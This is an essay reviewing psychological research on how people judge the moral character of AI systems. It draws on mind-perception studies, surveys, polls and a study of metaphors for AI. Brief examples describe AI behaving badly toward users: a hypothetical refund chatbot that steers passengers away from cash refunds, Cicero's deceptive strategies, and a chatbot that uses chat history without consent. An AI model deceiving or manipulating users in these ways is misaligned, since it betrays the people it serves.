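# How People Judge the Moral Character of AI Systems

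## What it means to see an AI as good or bad

Moral character attribution is the judgement that an agent is disposed to be good, bad, or neither. People routinely make such judgements about neighbours and politicians, often on thin evidence. Many now also judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way, especially chatbots, whose replies in ordinary language give people something like conduct to judge. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge one another's character. Their work on AI is newer, and much of it measures related qualities, such as how warm, threatening or trustworthy a system seems. The three main readings of the results are that people see AI as morally neutral, as well-meaning, or as a threat. Which reading fits depends a good deal on what the researchers asked.

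### Five questions about one chatbot

Whether an AI means well is a question about its character, and it is separate from other questions people might ask about the AI. A passenger could believe that an airline's refund chatbot can plan and feel, that people can fairly blame it when a refund goes missing, and that they can wrong it by abusing it for an hour, without having any view on whether it means well.

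Mind perception means crediting something with mental capacities, such as planning and feeling. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) mapped these capacities using online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, including a frog, a five-year-old girl, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys covered a single capacity, such as feeling pain. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the 18 capacities fell into two groups. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, covered seven, including self-control, memory and thought. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered eleven, including hunger, fear and joy. People can attribute one to a character without much of the other. For example, respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience.

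Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, and moral patiency is the capacity to be wronged. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people see AI, uses the same two terms. Gray and colleagues found that people link moral agency to a mind's agency and moral patiency to its experience. When they asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26).

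Gray and Wegner (2009) illustrate the difference with an adult and a child. People see the child as more vulnerable to harm, and they more often hold the adult responsible for both harming and helping. Because moral agency covers both, a nurse and a poisoner have the same moral agency. A passenger who blames the refund chatbot therefore treats it as able to do wrong, but has not yet judged its character to be bad.

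The 2007 survey lists "morality" as one of seven agency capacities, alongside memory and planning. It treats morality as something a mind can do, and a clever villain might have plenty of that ability. Respondents who credit a robot with it are therefore not saying that the robot is good.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) distinguish mind perception, which ascribes mental capacities, from moral judgement, which labels entities good or bad, or acts right or wrong. They also argue that mind perception is the essence of moral judgement, but one can accept the definitions without accepting that theory of how people judge. Moral judgements can be about an act or about a character. Hartman et al. (2022) call acts transparent and character opaque. If someone says the opposite of what is true, observers can see the lie, but they have to infer the person's intentions and reasons to judge whether the liar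 is a bad person. If the chatbot gives a passenger the wrong deadline for a claim, anyone can check the deadline, but it takes much more inference to judge whether the chatbot is disposed to mislead people, or is disposed to anything at all.

### Warmth, competence and honesty

In the best-known account, people judge strangers on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, phrase the question behind warmth as "Does this person wish me harm?" and the question behind competence as "Can this person enact those intentions?" Warmth covers traits related to perceived intent, and competence covers traits related to perceived ability. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) applies these standard definitions to robots.

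Moral character seems to fall under warmth, but researchers have used that term for very different things. Goodwin (2015) notes, for example, that one set of studies measured warmth as friendliness, niceness and sociability, and another as morality, trustworthiness, sincerity, kindness and friendliness. Goodwin gives two examples of people whose sociability and morality differed. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students, while L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, had great charm but, in Goodwin's view, a dubious moral character.

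Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, found that morality and sociability are separate factors in how people evaluate groups they belong to. The traits split into three factors: morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy), sociability (likeable, warm, friendly) and competence (competent, intelligent, skilled). Morality mattered most to how well people thought of their own group.

In *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) asked participants to rate how useful each of a set of traits would be for judging someone's morality and, separately, someone's warmth, on scales from 1 to 9. Traits such as honest, fair and loyal averaged 7.64 for morality and 5.50 for warmth, while traits such as sociable, funny and easygoing averaged 5.15 for morality and 7.32 for warmth. Kind, helpful and forgiving were among the traits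 that scored high on both, which is probably why morality and warmth are so easy to confuse. When participants judged people they knew, or US presidents, the purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as the purely warm ones did. Goodwin and colleagues also described imaginary people in twelve roles, from surgeon to shop cashier. Moral traits shaped impressions more than warm traits did in nine of the roles, and the two mattered equally in the other three.

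All of those targets were human, and people may not weigh a machine's honesty in the same way. But the distinction may matter even more for chatbots, because a company can make a chatbot friendly by adjusting its tone, and a friendly tone is poor evidence of honesty. If passengers rate the refund chatbot high on "warm" and "likeable", they may be judging only its tone.

The word "warmth" still causes confusion in current work. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes warmth as the standard measure of moral character. In its two studies, people rated the senders of thanks and apologies as less warm when the messages were labelled as AI-assisted, and the paper reports this as a lower rating of the sender's character. That may be right, but a thank-you note written with software may also just seem less friendly. These ratings were also of the human sender,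 not the AI. Christoforakos and colleagues used "warmth" for something closer to character, varying a robot's warmth by making its intentions more or less compatible with those of a human player. Treating both results as findings about "warmth" therefore risks comparing apparent friendliness with apparent good will.

### Being able to be moral, and being good

Calling an agent "moral" can mean that it is capable of moral reasoning and action, as opposed to having nothing to do with morality, or that it is morally good, as opposed to immoral. Myers and Everett take this distinction from the developmental psychologist Audun Dahl. A survey question that uses the word without defining it leaves respondents to choose between the two meanings. In *What We Do When We Define Morality*, Dahl (2023) wants psychologists to define the term before they use it. He defines morality as obligatory concerns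 with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, together with the reasoning, emotions and actions that arise from those concerns. He adds that psychology has no special tools for deciding which acts are right.

*Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* (Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman, 2023) replied that this is too narrow. Ordinary people condemn eating taboo foods, for example, on grounds that have little to do with rights or fairness, and they judge character by such acts. In studies of moral character in particular, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues want to know whether participants themselves regard the matter as moral. Both sides have a point about AI. A researcher who asks "How moral is this chatbot?" needs to know what the question is meant to measure, and must accept that respondents will answer using their own meaning of "moral".

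Myers and Everett draw a finer distinction, between moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, foreseeing harm and being able to justify a choice. They measure it with three items, one of which is whether an imaginary system, OmegaAI, "can explain or justify why its action was right or wrong". Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, and a sample item is "How motivated to help others do you think OmegaAI is?" The standard example of competence without motivation is the intelligent psychopath, who can predict what others will condemn but isn't motivated to avoid it. In Myers and Everett's experiments, people inferred both competence and motivation from a machine's intelligence, but inferred competence more strongly.

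Of the two, only motivation bears on character. The measure is imperfect because its fairness item includes being unbiased and impartial, and something can be impartial without caring about anyone, as a coin toss is. A respondent could rate OmegaAI highly on that item because they think it has no feelings to bias it, which is close to the opposite of thinking it cares about people.

People can also expect AI to be good without believing that it is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports broad support for AI systems having moral responsibilities, such as acting fairly and respecting others. That is a view about how AI should behave, and someone who thinks current systems behave appallingly could hold it especially strongly.

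"Bad" has a further ambiguity, because people also use it for things that work poorly, such as brakes and batteries. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts and distinguished functional badness (the machine is broken or performs poorly) from moral badness (it violates a norm). She showed participants an invented exchange in which a chatbot, asked to help structure a paper, recommends chaos and calls logical consistency a prison. Twenty-five of the 28 called this bad behaviour. Their complaints included 36 mentions of belligerence, such as arguing with the user or forcing ideas on them, which sounds like a judgement of conduct. But they also included 27 mentions of the chatbot not doing its job and 13 of some fault, such as hacking or a system "gone haywire". Counting only the "bad" answers would have combined all these complaints.

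### The system, the technology and the company

A person who says "AI is bad" may not have any particular system in mind. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found one debate about what kind of mind an AI system has, from passive tool to something humanlike, and a separate debate about the morality of AI, which was about how people use the technology and, above all, whether to slow or speed up its development. Someone can want AI development to stop and still think a refund chatbot is decent.

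Some researchers deliberately distinguish between different attitudes toward AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) measured how much mind people saw in an AI called Corion, and separately measured moral consideration for AI, perceived threat, and support for bans on advanced AI development. Perceived threat is the expectation that AI will cause harm, whether or not people think it intends to.

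Some people attribute what is bad about an AI to the people who build or use it. In Banks's interviews, 17 of the 28 participants brought up problematic human uses when she asked how AI can be bad. One called such misuse "a people problem", and another thought that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". In a second scenario, a chatbot won three coin tosses in a row against a user, who then had to donate to charity. Twenty participants called that bad behaviour, mostly describing some kind of trickery. Some, though, blamed programmers who were out for money. Those participants judged the company harshly, not the chatbot. If a survey lets them rate only the chatbot, they must either give the chatbot a low score for its maker's conduct or give a mild score that hides what they think.

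### What a score in the middle can hide

Surveys often use a scale from 1 to 7, and many people choose 4. Some scales label that number. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) defined 4 as neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and people gave an average of 4.12 to a company that inspects an AI employee's internal decision-making without informing the AI. They were judging the company's action, not the AI's character. Even with the label, an average near 4 could come from general indifference or from opposing views that cancelled out. A respondent who found the idea of informing an AI absurd also had no better number to choose.

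Suppose that after a cancelled flight, an airline asks passengers to rate the character of its refund chatbot from 1 (very bad) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (very good). Joan ticks 4 because she thinks the chatbot has no character to rate and the form won't let her skip the question. Keith also ticks 4, but because he thinks the chatbot was honest about the rules and then pushy about vouchers, so he chooses the midpoint. A week later, a newspaper reports that the chatbot had been steering passengers away from cash refunds on the airline's instructions. Keith lowers his rating to 2, while Joan keeps hers at 4 and decides never to fly with the airline again.

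Now suppose 100 passengers answered. Fifty reason like Joan and tick 4, thirty think the chatbot means well and tick 6, and twenty think it is out to cheat them and tick 2. The average of 4.2 would fit a headline that passengers see the chatbot as morally neutral, even though none of them holds that view.

"Neutral" should mean that someone has considered the system's character and found it neither good nor bad. "The question does not apply" means there is no character to assess, and "I do not know" means there may be one but the respondent can't tell what it is like. Keith's mixed verdict differs from all three. Interviews can reveal differences that a single rating hides. When Banks described a chatbot that reveals it has been using a person's entire chat history to improve its performance and profitability, 15 of her 28 participants gave mixed or ambiguous answers. Ten weighed something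 good against something bad, such as better performance against missing consent. Five thought the user should have known better. One participant was neutral because, in their view, AI "kind of exists within a society" and will promote what that society promotes. On a form, all of them might have ticked the middle box. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by first asking whether the system has a moral character at all, and by offering "does not apply" and "do not know" as separate options.

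Scales that measure only how moral something is have the same problem at the low end. In their earlier studies, Myers and Everett asked "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?" on a scale from 1, "Not at all", to 7, "Very much". *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* used nearly the same question for pictures of a human and several robots. The human was rated most moral and a robot labelled Ishiguro least. Because such a scale has no number for "wicked", a respondent who thinks a robot is malicious and one who thinks it is a piece of equipment both belong at 1. A rise from 1 to 4 could mean that people think better of the machine, or only that they have started to see it as something that can have morals.

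## The view that AI has little character because it has little mind

On the neutral reading, most people who put a robot at the bottom of a morality scale see it as a piece of equipment and have nothing against it. They see very little in it that could be good or bad, because character depends partly on what someone wants, and they doubt that a machine wants anything.

If an airline employee volunteers to a passenger that she can have cash instead of a voucher, she may well think better of him, since he could have kept quiet and pleased his boss. She gets the same cash if a refund chatbot tells her, but she has less reason to admire the chatbot, because as far as she knows it had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. She might call an employee who hid the cash option greedy or spineless. If the chatbot hid it, she would probably suppose that someone at the airline had set it up to do so, and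 be angry at them instead.

Whether an AI seems to have feelings matters as much as whether it seems to have aims, because many of the traits people admire are ways of handling a feeling or desire well. Courage involves handling fear, and generosity involves handling the wish to keep one's money. Someone who thinks a firefighting robot can't be afraid will hesitate to call it brave for driving into a burning building or cowardly for stopping at the door. A machine could therefore plan brilliantly and still seem to people to have little or no character.

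*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) suggests that people make moral judgements using a mental template of an agent who intends something and a patient who suffers. This would explain why people who see no intention in a chatbot find little in it to praise or blame, since it fits the role of agent badly. Some philosophers of virtue hold a related view. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence*, for example, describes becoming virtuous as a development in stages that requires psychological capacities such as perception, imagination and foresight, as well as the right behaviour.

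People who see no motives in a machine can still praise or blame whoever built it. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Ethics came up when participants talked about the role of technology in society, and experts and non-experts alike focused on AI as something that people make and use. The participants in Banks's interviews who blamed bad AI on its users or programmers reasoned similarly. Forty-five interviews are too few to establish how common the view is, though, and people are more likely to bring up companies and users in a general conversation about AI and society than when asked about one chatbot's lie.

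### Less credit and less discredit

In *Artificial Virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) tested whether people attribute moral character to machines at all. Participants read about a human or an AI that behaved either virtuously or viciously, then judged how much virtue or vice the agent had. The scenarios covered five domains traditional in virtue ethics: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. The key comparison is between a human and an AI that behave equally well or badly.

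Participants made weaker judgements about the AI than about the human, but they explained their judgements of the AI in more varied and complex ways. Gamez and colleagues concluded that virtuous machines could belong to the moral community on "relational" views, which base membership on how people relate to something, although the relationship might differ in substance from one between humans.

A weaker average could mean that nearly everyone gives an honest AI somewhat less credit than an honest person. It could also arise if, say, a third of participants find the question silly and give the AI the lowest score, while the rest rate it exactly as they would a human. Only that third would hold the neutral view in its strict form. People's explanations vary, which makes a mixture like this plausible.

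*Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) reports two more experiments by the same research team, with 613 and 584 participants. Both again used short scenarios in the five domains and varied whether the actor was a human or an AI and whether it behaved well or badly. Participants attributed less virtue to an AI than to a human after a good act, and less vice after a bad one.

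That pattern is good evidence for the neutral reading. Participants gave the AI less credit for honesty and less discredit for dishonesty, as one would expect if they thought that an AI's conduct reveals less about what it is like. If they had simply disliked machines, they should have given the AI less credit for honesty but more discredit for dishonesty. Fondness for machines should have had the opposite effect.

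It is less clear that they were right to think so, even by ordinary standards of virtue. Gamez and colleagues point out that people often respond well to moral situations without consciously consulting any rule. They treat virtue, roughly, as responding reliably to what is important in a situation, and they think a machine with opaque inner workings could resemble a virtuous agent closely enough to count as one. A user who has repeatedly seen a chatbot admit its mistakes might call it honest and mean only that it reliably admits them. The neutral reading is most convincing to people who think honesty also requires caring about the truth.

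Both papers appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had held a long conversation with an AI. Participants judged imaginary systems, and any figure for how much weaker their judgements were applies to that period. The direction of the effect may have lasted longer. *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people respond less strongly to unethical decisions when an AI makes them. But this finding concerns reactions to decisions, and someone can be less outraged by a decision without having formed any view of the decision-maker's character.

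### Does a lack of mind explain the gap?

Shank and colleagues also wanted to know why people judged the AI's character more weakly. They measured two kinds of perceived mind, experiential (emotions, sensations and past experiences) and agentic (intentions, behaviour and the capacity for action). They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much one thing affects another through a third.

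In an invented example, 100 people read about a human bank clerk who admits an error, and another 100 read about an AI clerk that does the same. Each person rates the clerk's honesty from 0 to 10. The human averages 8 and the AI averages 6, so the gap to explain is 2 points.

The analyst next compares how much feeling people saw in each clerk. Suppose the human averages 9 out of 10 and the AI averages 3, a difference of 6 points. Suppose also that, among people who read about the same clerk, those who saw one more point of feeling tended to rate its honesty 0.2 points higher. Multiplying 6 by 0.2 gives 1.2, so on this analysis perceived feeling accounts for 1.2 points of the 2-point gap in honesty, and something else accounts for the other 0.8. When a study measures two kinds of perceived mind, the analyst estimates the link between each kind and honesty at the same time, then compares the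 two products.

Shank and colleagues found that experiential and agentic mind both mediated the gap, experiential mind more strongly. Their measure counted intentions as part of agentic mind, so the result fits the firefighting robot case better than it fits a simple claim that machines have no intentions. People may accept that an AI has aims but still doubt that it cares about them. Myers and Everett's distinction between moral competence and moral motivation is consistent with this.

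However, experience could be the bigger mediator even if each point of agency mattered more to people's view of character, because each product also depends on how far machines are seen to fall short. People usually credit machines with much less feeling than planning. In the 2007 mind survey, for instance, respondents gave the robot Kismet a moderate amount of agency but about as much experience as a dead person.

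A more basic problem is that the link between perceived mind and character, the 0.2 in the example, is only a correlation. The researchers decided which participants would read about an AI, so they can say that the actor's identity caused the difference in character judgements, but they did not decide how much mind each participant would see. A participant impressed by an honest AI might have concluded that anything so decent must have some feelings, in which case the character judgement came first. Or some people may be inclined to see human traits of every kind in machines, and so rate both feelings and honesty highly. Either way, the arithmetic would be the same, and a lack of perceived mind would appear to have caused the weaker judgements.

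A better test is to vary how much mind people see in a machine and measure how their judgements change. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a randomised experiment of this kind, based on the idea that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans mostly by intentions. When participants saw more agency in a machine, they judged it more as they would judge a human. Seeing more capacity for experience in it had no such effect.

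This result is nearly the opposite of what the mediation analysis suggests. Both can be right, because the 2022 experiment did not ask about virtue or vice. People might judge a machine's acts by its intentions if it can plan, but still judge its character more by whether it can feel. However, the evidence that feeling matters most to character comes from the mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than the experiment.

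*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults that show how easily perceptions of mind can change. Participants read seven statements and a short anecdote about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze enters the room, and Corion switches itself on, stops doing maths and decides to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, the breeze gives Corion intense pleasure. Other participants read that Corion could not act or feel in these ways. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

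In the first experiment, the autonomous description raised Corion's average score for autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. In the second, the sentient description raised its score for sentience from 6 to 69. The autonomous description also raised a general measure of mind, which covered both thinking and feeling, by about 28 points, and the sentient description raised it by about 45. If people's view of an AI's character depends on how much mind they see in it, the neutral reading may describe only how they think about today's systems, and a few paragraphs of description might be enough to change their view.

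Moral reactions changed much less in these experiments. Agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" rose by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale when Corion was autonomous. It rose by about 0.3 when Corion was sentient, too little to rule out chance, but sentience had a clear effect in the two larger experiments that followed. The changes may have been small partly because the statements were about robots and AIs in general, so a reader could feel sorry for Corion without thinking differently about other machines. Autonomy also made people expect slightly more harm from AI in all three experiments that varied it.

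People also did not judge thinking and feeling separately. When they read only that Corion could feel, they rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, and when they read only that it could act independently, they rated its sentience about 30 points higher. This makes it harder to trust any analysis that assigns separate effects to experience and agency.

No participant in the four experiments was asked whether Corion was honest, kind or malicious. Researchers could test the neutral reading directly by having Corion tell a lie, varying only whether it could feel, and asking people how dishonest it was.

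### Responsibility runs ahead of mind

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) found that people hold current AI systems responsible for more than would be expected if they had to see a mind before making any moral judgement. The study analysed answers from 975 people in a US sample recruited to be representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Its 26 entities included 14 AI systems, along with animals, objects, a river, a corporation and two kinds of human. Each person rated 13 of them, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description.

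Participants answered two questions about each capacity on scales from 0 to 100. For agency, they rated how capable the entity was of making plans and exercising self-control, and for experience, how capable it was of feeling pain and pleasure. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

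| What people rated (0–100) | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

The first two rows fit the neutral reading well. Even the AI that people thought most capable of feeling scored far below an ant, and ChatGPT's score for experience was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. The row for moral agency is harder to explain, because ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee, the highest-scoring nonhuman animal.

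The mismatch is particularly clear for Cicero. People gave it the most agency of any AI, and its description said that it could use deceptive strategies, which might suggest a bad character. Yet it scored higher on moral agency than only Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. After the Tesla, the highest moral agency scores went to the mental health chatbot Wysa, the humanoid robot Sophia and the companion chatbot Replika.

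Ladak and colleagues suggest that the stakes may explain this. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can worsen a vulnerable person's condition, whereas Cicero can at most betray someone in a board game. They also suggest that people may look for something to hold responsible when it is unclear which human is at fault. Gray, Young and Waytz's theory makes a similar prediction. It holds that people who see a victim tend to look for an agent, so a serious enough injury could lead them to treat a car as an agent even if they had seen very little mind in it before.

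Perceived mind mattered somewhat. Across the 14 AIs, each extra point of agency was associated with a 0.28-point increase in moral agency, and each extra point of experience with a 0.26-point increase. But the same equation predicts a moral agency score of about 32 for an AI that a participant rates as having no agency or experience. Together, agency and experience accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings.

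Experience was also more strongly linked to moral agency for the AIs than for the other entities, for which there was almost no link after controlling for agency. This agrees with Shank and colleagues' result. People may assume that an adult human can feel, and so consider whether something can feel only when they judge a machine.

A defender of the neutral reading can reply that responsibility is different from character, since participants could hold the Tesla responsible for a crash without thinking it meant well or badly. Some may have said it would be very wrong for the car to harm a person only because they were thinking of how terrible the harm would be. Others may have been thinking of Tesla the company. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not fully separate an AI from its makers, though after further analysis they think this is unlikely to explain their findings.

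I think this reply saves the conclusion that AI seems to have little character, but at some cost to the argument for it.

According to this view, people make weak moral judgements about machines because they see little mind in them. But participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues saw little mind in a Tesla and still made a fairly strong moral judgement about it.

Corporations raise a similar difficulty. Participants rated the corporation high in agency, low in experience and higher in moral agency than any of the AIs. People also often call companies greedy or decent, though few think a company can feel pain. If a company can have a character without feelings, a lack of feelings can't fully explain why a chatbot seems to have no character. One answer is that "greedy" really describes the people who make up the company, who do have feelings and motives. But people also build and run chatbots,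 so a user could call a chatbot greedy in the same sense.

### Where the blame goes

The neutral reading also implies that when an AI does something wrong, people will blame its makers or users. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, tested this with seven events from the news. In one, an AI judge of a beauty contest picked mostly light-skinned winners, and the media called it "racist". The researchers varied whether the event included a moral violation and whether participants received information about the AI's algorithm.

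When the event included a violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the users. They also credited the AI with moderate awareness, intention and responsibility. Those who saw more mind in the AI tended to attribute more intention and wrongness to it.

This counts against the idea that blame simply passes to the makers, but it does not mean that the AI received most of the blame. The comparison is between versions of an event with and without a violation. Some participants may have thought it wrong to hold a beauty contest with an AI judge at all, and so blamed the organisers just as much when the results were fair. The makers' share of the blame could then have been large in both versions, and no larger in the one with a violation.

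Even when the event included a moral violation, only 43.5% of participants said they were sure that one had occurred. Information about the algorithm made participants more likely to report a violation, so the technical explanation did not lead them to dismiss the event as a malfunction.

"Racist" can describe a person's character or conduct, and a reader who calls the beauty judge racist could mean either. Some readers might mean that the software is hostile to people with dark skin, and others only that it reliably ranks them lower, whatever the reason. Only the first meaning attributes a bad motive to the AI, and a rating of wrongness doesn't show which meaning a reader had in mind.

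### What surveys have asked

No published survey appears to have asked people simply whether AI is benevolent, malevolent or neutral. The closest is a poll by the survey company Verasight, *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*. In February and March 2025, it asked 1,000 US adults to rate how moral AI is, from 1 ("extremely immoral") to 7 ("extremely moral"). Respondents could therefore rate AI as immoral, which a scale starting at "not at all moral" would not allow.

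| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 (extremely immoral) | 8.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 | 38.7% |
| 5 | 14.9% |
| 6 | 5.8% |
| 7 (extremely moral) | 4.8% |

The midpoint was the most common answer, but the headline's "most" overstates its share, since about six in ten people chose something else. More people leaned towards immoral (36%) than towards moral (25%), and more than half of those who leaned either way chose an answer only one step from the middle. The average was about 3.8.

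Verasight describes the people who chose 4 as seeing AI as neither moral nor immoral. Its question defined only the two ends of the scale, so some of them may have had a mixed view or none at all. The question was also about AI as a whole, not any one system. Middle answers are popular on other questions about AI as well. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents gave one in a Pew survey that asked whether they were more excited or more concerned.

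Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports a June 2025 poll of another 1,000 adults that used the word "neutral". In that poll, 35% agreed that generative AI is a neutral tool and that everything depends on how people use it, 39% said that it is not neutral because it comes with a set of assumptions however people use it, and 26% were unsure. A person could reject "neutral" because they think that a chatbot takes American habits for granted, without thinking that it means anyone well or ill. Given how many people were unsure, some of those who chose 4 in the morality poll might also have preferred that answer, which was not among that poll's results.

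A third poll, from September 2025, bears more directly on the premise that people see few motives in machines. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely does not have intentions, 37% said it probably or definitely does, and 16% were not sure. Only 353 of the survey's 1,519 respondents answered the question, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, though Verasight presents the results as the views of Americans in general.

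Those 353 respondents were probably an unusual group. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* draws on the same survey, reports the same number of respondents, and describes them as adults who have used AI for mental health or emotional support. People who confide in a chatbot may be more likely than others to see intentions in it, so the 37% could be too high for the public as a whole. But 56% of the respondents reported little or no attachment to the AI they used most.

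Even so, more than a third of them thought their assistant had intentions, which is a lot of people if the neutral reading is right. The pollsters did not ask whether they thought those intentions were good.

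## The view that AI means well

The best evidence that Americans think well of AI comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). *From tools to thieves* asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The question didn't mention goodness, and participants could write anything. Most of their comparisons scored as warm, and the comparisons became warmer over the period of the study.

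The study built on earlier research, including *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Artificial Intelligence* by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), which took the two dimensions people use to judge strangers and applied them to AI. If people judge AI on warmth, some may find it warm, so the neutral reading is incomplete.

### Twenty ways to describe AI

Cheng and colleagues recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and told participants not to worry about accuracy. To screen out answers written by chatbots, they generated 100 answers with ChatGPT and removed 276 responses that closely resembled one of these. The final set contained 11,790 metaphors.

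Software sorted similar metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. About one metaphor in ten fitted none of them.

| Share of metaphors | What people compared AI to |
|---|---|
| 10% each | A tool; a brain |
| 9% | A search engine |
| 8% each | An assistant; a robot |
| 7% | A computer |
| 5% each | A library; a force shaping the future |
| 4% each | A genie; a mirror; a child |
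| 3% each | A synthesizer (something that combines ingredients); a teacher |
| 2% each | A friend; a lifeform; an animal; an unexplored realm |
| 1% each | A god; a character from folklore |
| 0.5% | A thief |

Much of this list fits the neutral reading, since people don't generally think of tools like calculators as having good intentions. But over the period, comparisons to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers became less common, while comparisons to friends, teachers, assistants, children, robots and gods became more common. Only 57 people compared AI to a thief. A few participants explicitly credited AI with a good motive. One likened it to a pet that "wants to please you as best it can", and another to the film robot Wall-E, "trying very hard to do the right thing".

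### How a language model scores a metaphor

Cheng and colleagues used language models to score nearly 12,000 metaphors, such as "AI is a teacher", because people could not have read and rated that many consistently.

To score human-likeness, they used a model called RoBERTa, which predicts missing words. The method hides the word "AI" and compares how likely the model thinks "he" or "she" is to fill the gap with how likely it thinks "it" is:

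human-likeness = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.01. Together, the human pronouns are then 50 times as likely as "it", so the score is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. The metaphor counts as human-like because its score is above zero. For "AI is a calculator", the human pronouns might have a combined probability of 0.001 and "it" 0.40, for a score of about −6.

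To score each metaphor's warmth, Cheng and colleagues used a second model to turn it into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of words that earlier research had linked to warmth and subtracted the average for words linked to coldness, which gave them a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The researchers scored competence the same way, using different words.

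If each embedding had two numbers instead of 768, the warm words might average (0.6, 0.3) and the cold words (0.1, 0.3). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives (0.5, 0), so only the first number affects warmth. If the embedding of "AI is a teacher" is (0.1, 1), its cosine with (0.5, 0) is 0.1 divided by the embedding's length, or about 0.10, which makes the metaphor slightly warm.

On these measures, all 20 metaphors had positive average competence, and all but "thief" had positive average warmth. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%.

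The figure of 41% makes the change in warmth sound bigger than it was. The monthly averages were around 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the rise was only about 0.03. Few sentences score near 1, though, and even a small shift in the average can reflect a real change in what people write. The rises in human-likeness and warmth were also fairly separate. Across individual metaphors, the two had a correlation of only 0.17, which makes sense because a human metaphor can be warm, like "friend", or cold, like "thief".

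### Who gives warmer metaphors

| Group | Warmth | Competence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women and non-binary people | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Non-white participants, compared with white participants | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Older participants, compared with those aged 18 to 37 | No clear difference | Lower | Higher |

Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to describe AI as something like a person, but they had a lower opinion of it. They chose "robot" and "genie" more often, while men more often chose "teacher" and "search engine". Older participants compared AI to a friend more often than younger ones did, though their metaphors were no warmer overall. These older participants were mostly middle-aged. People aged 65 and over made up at most 3% of participants in any month, so the study provides little evidence about how retired people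 see AI.

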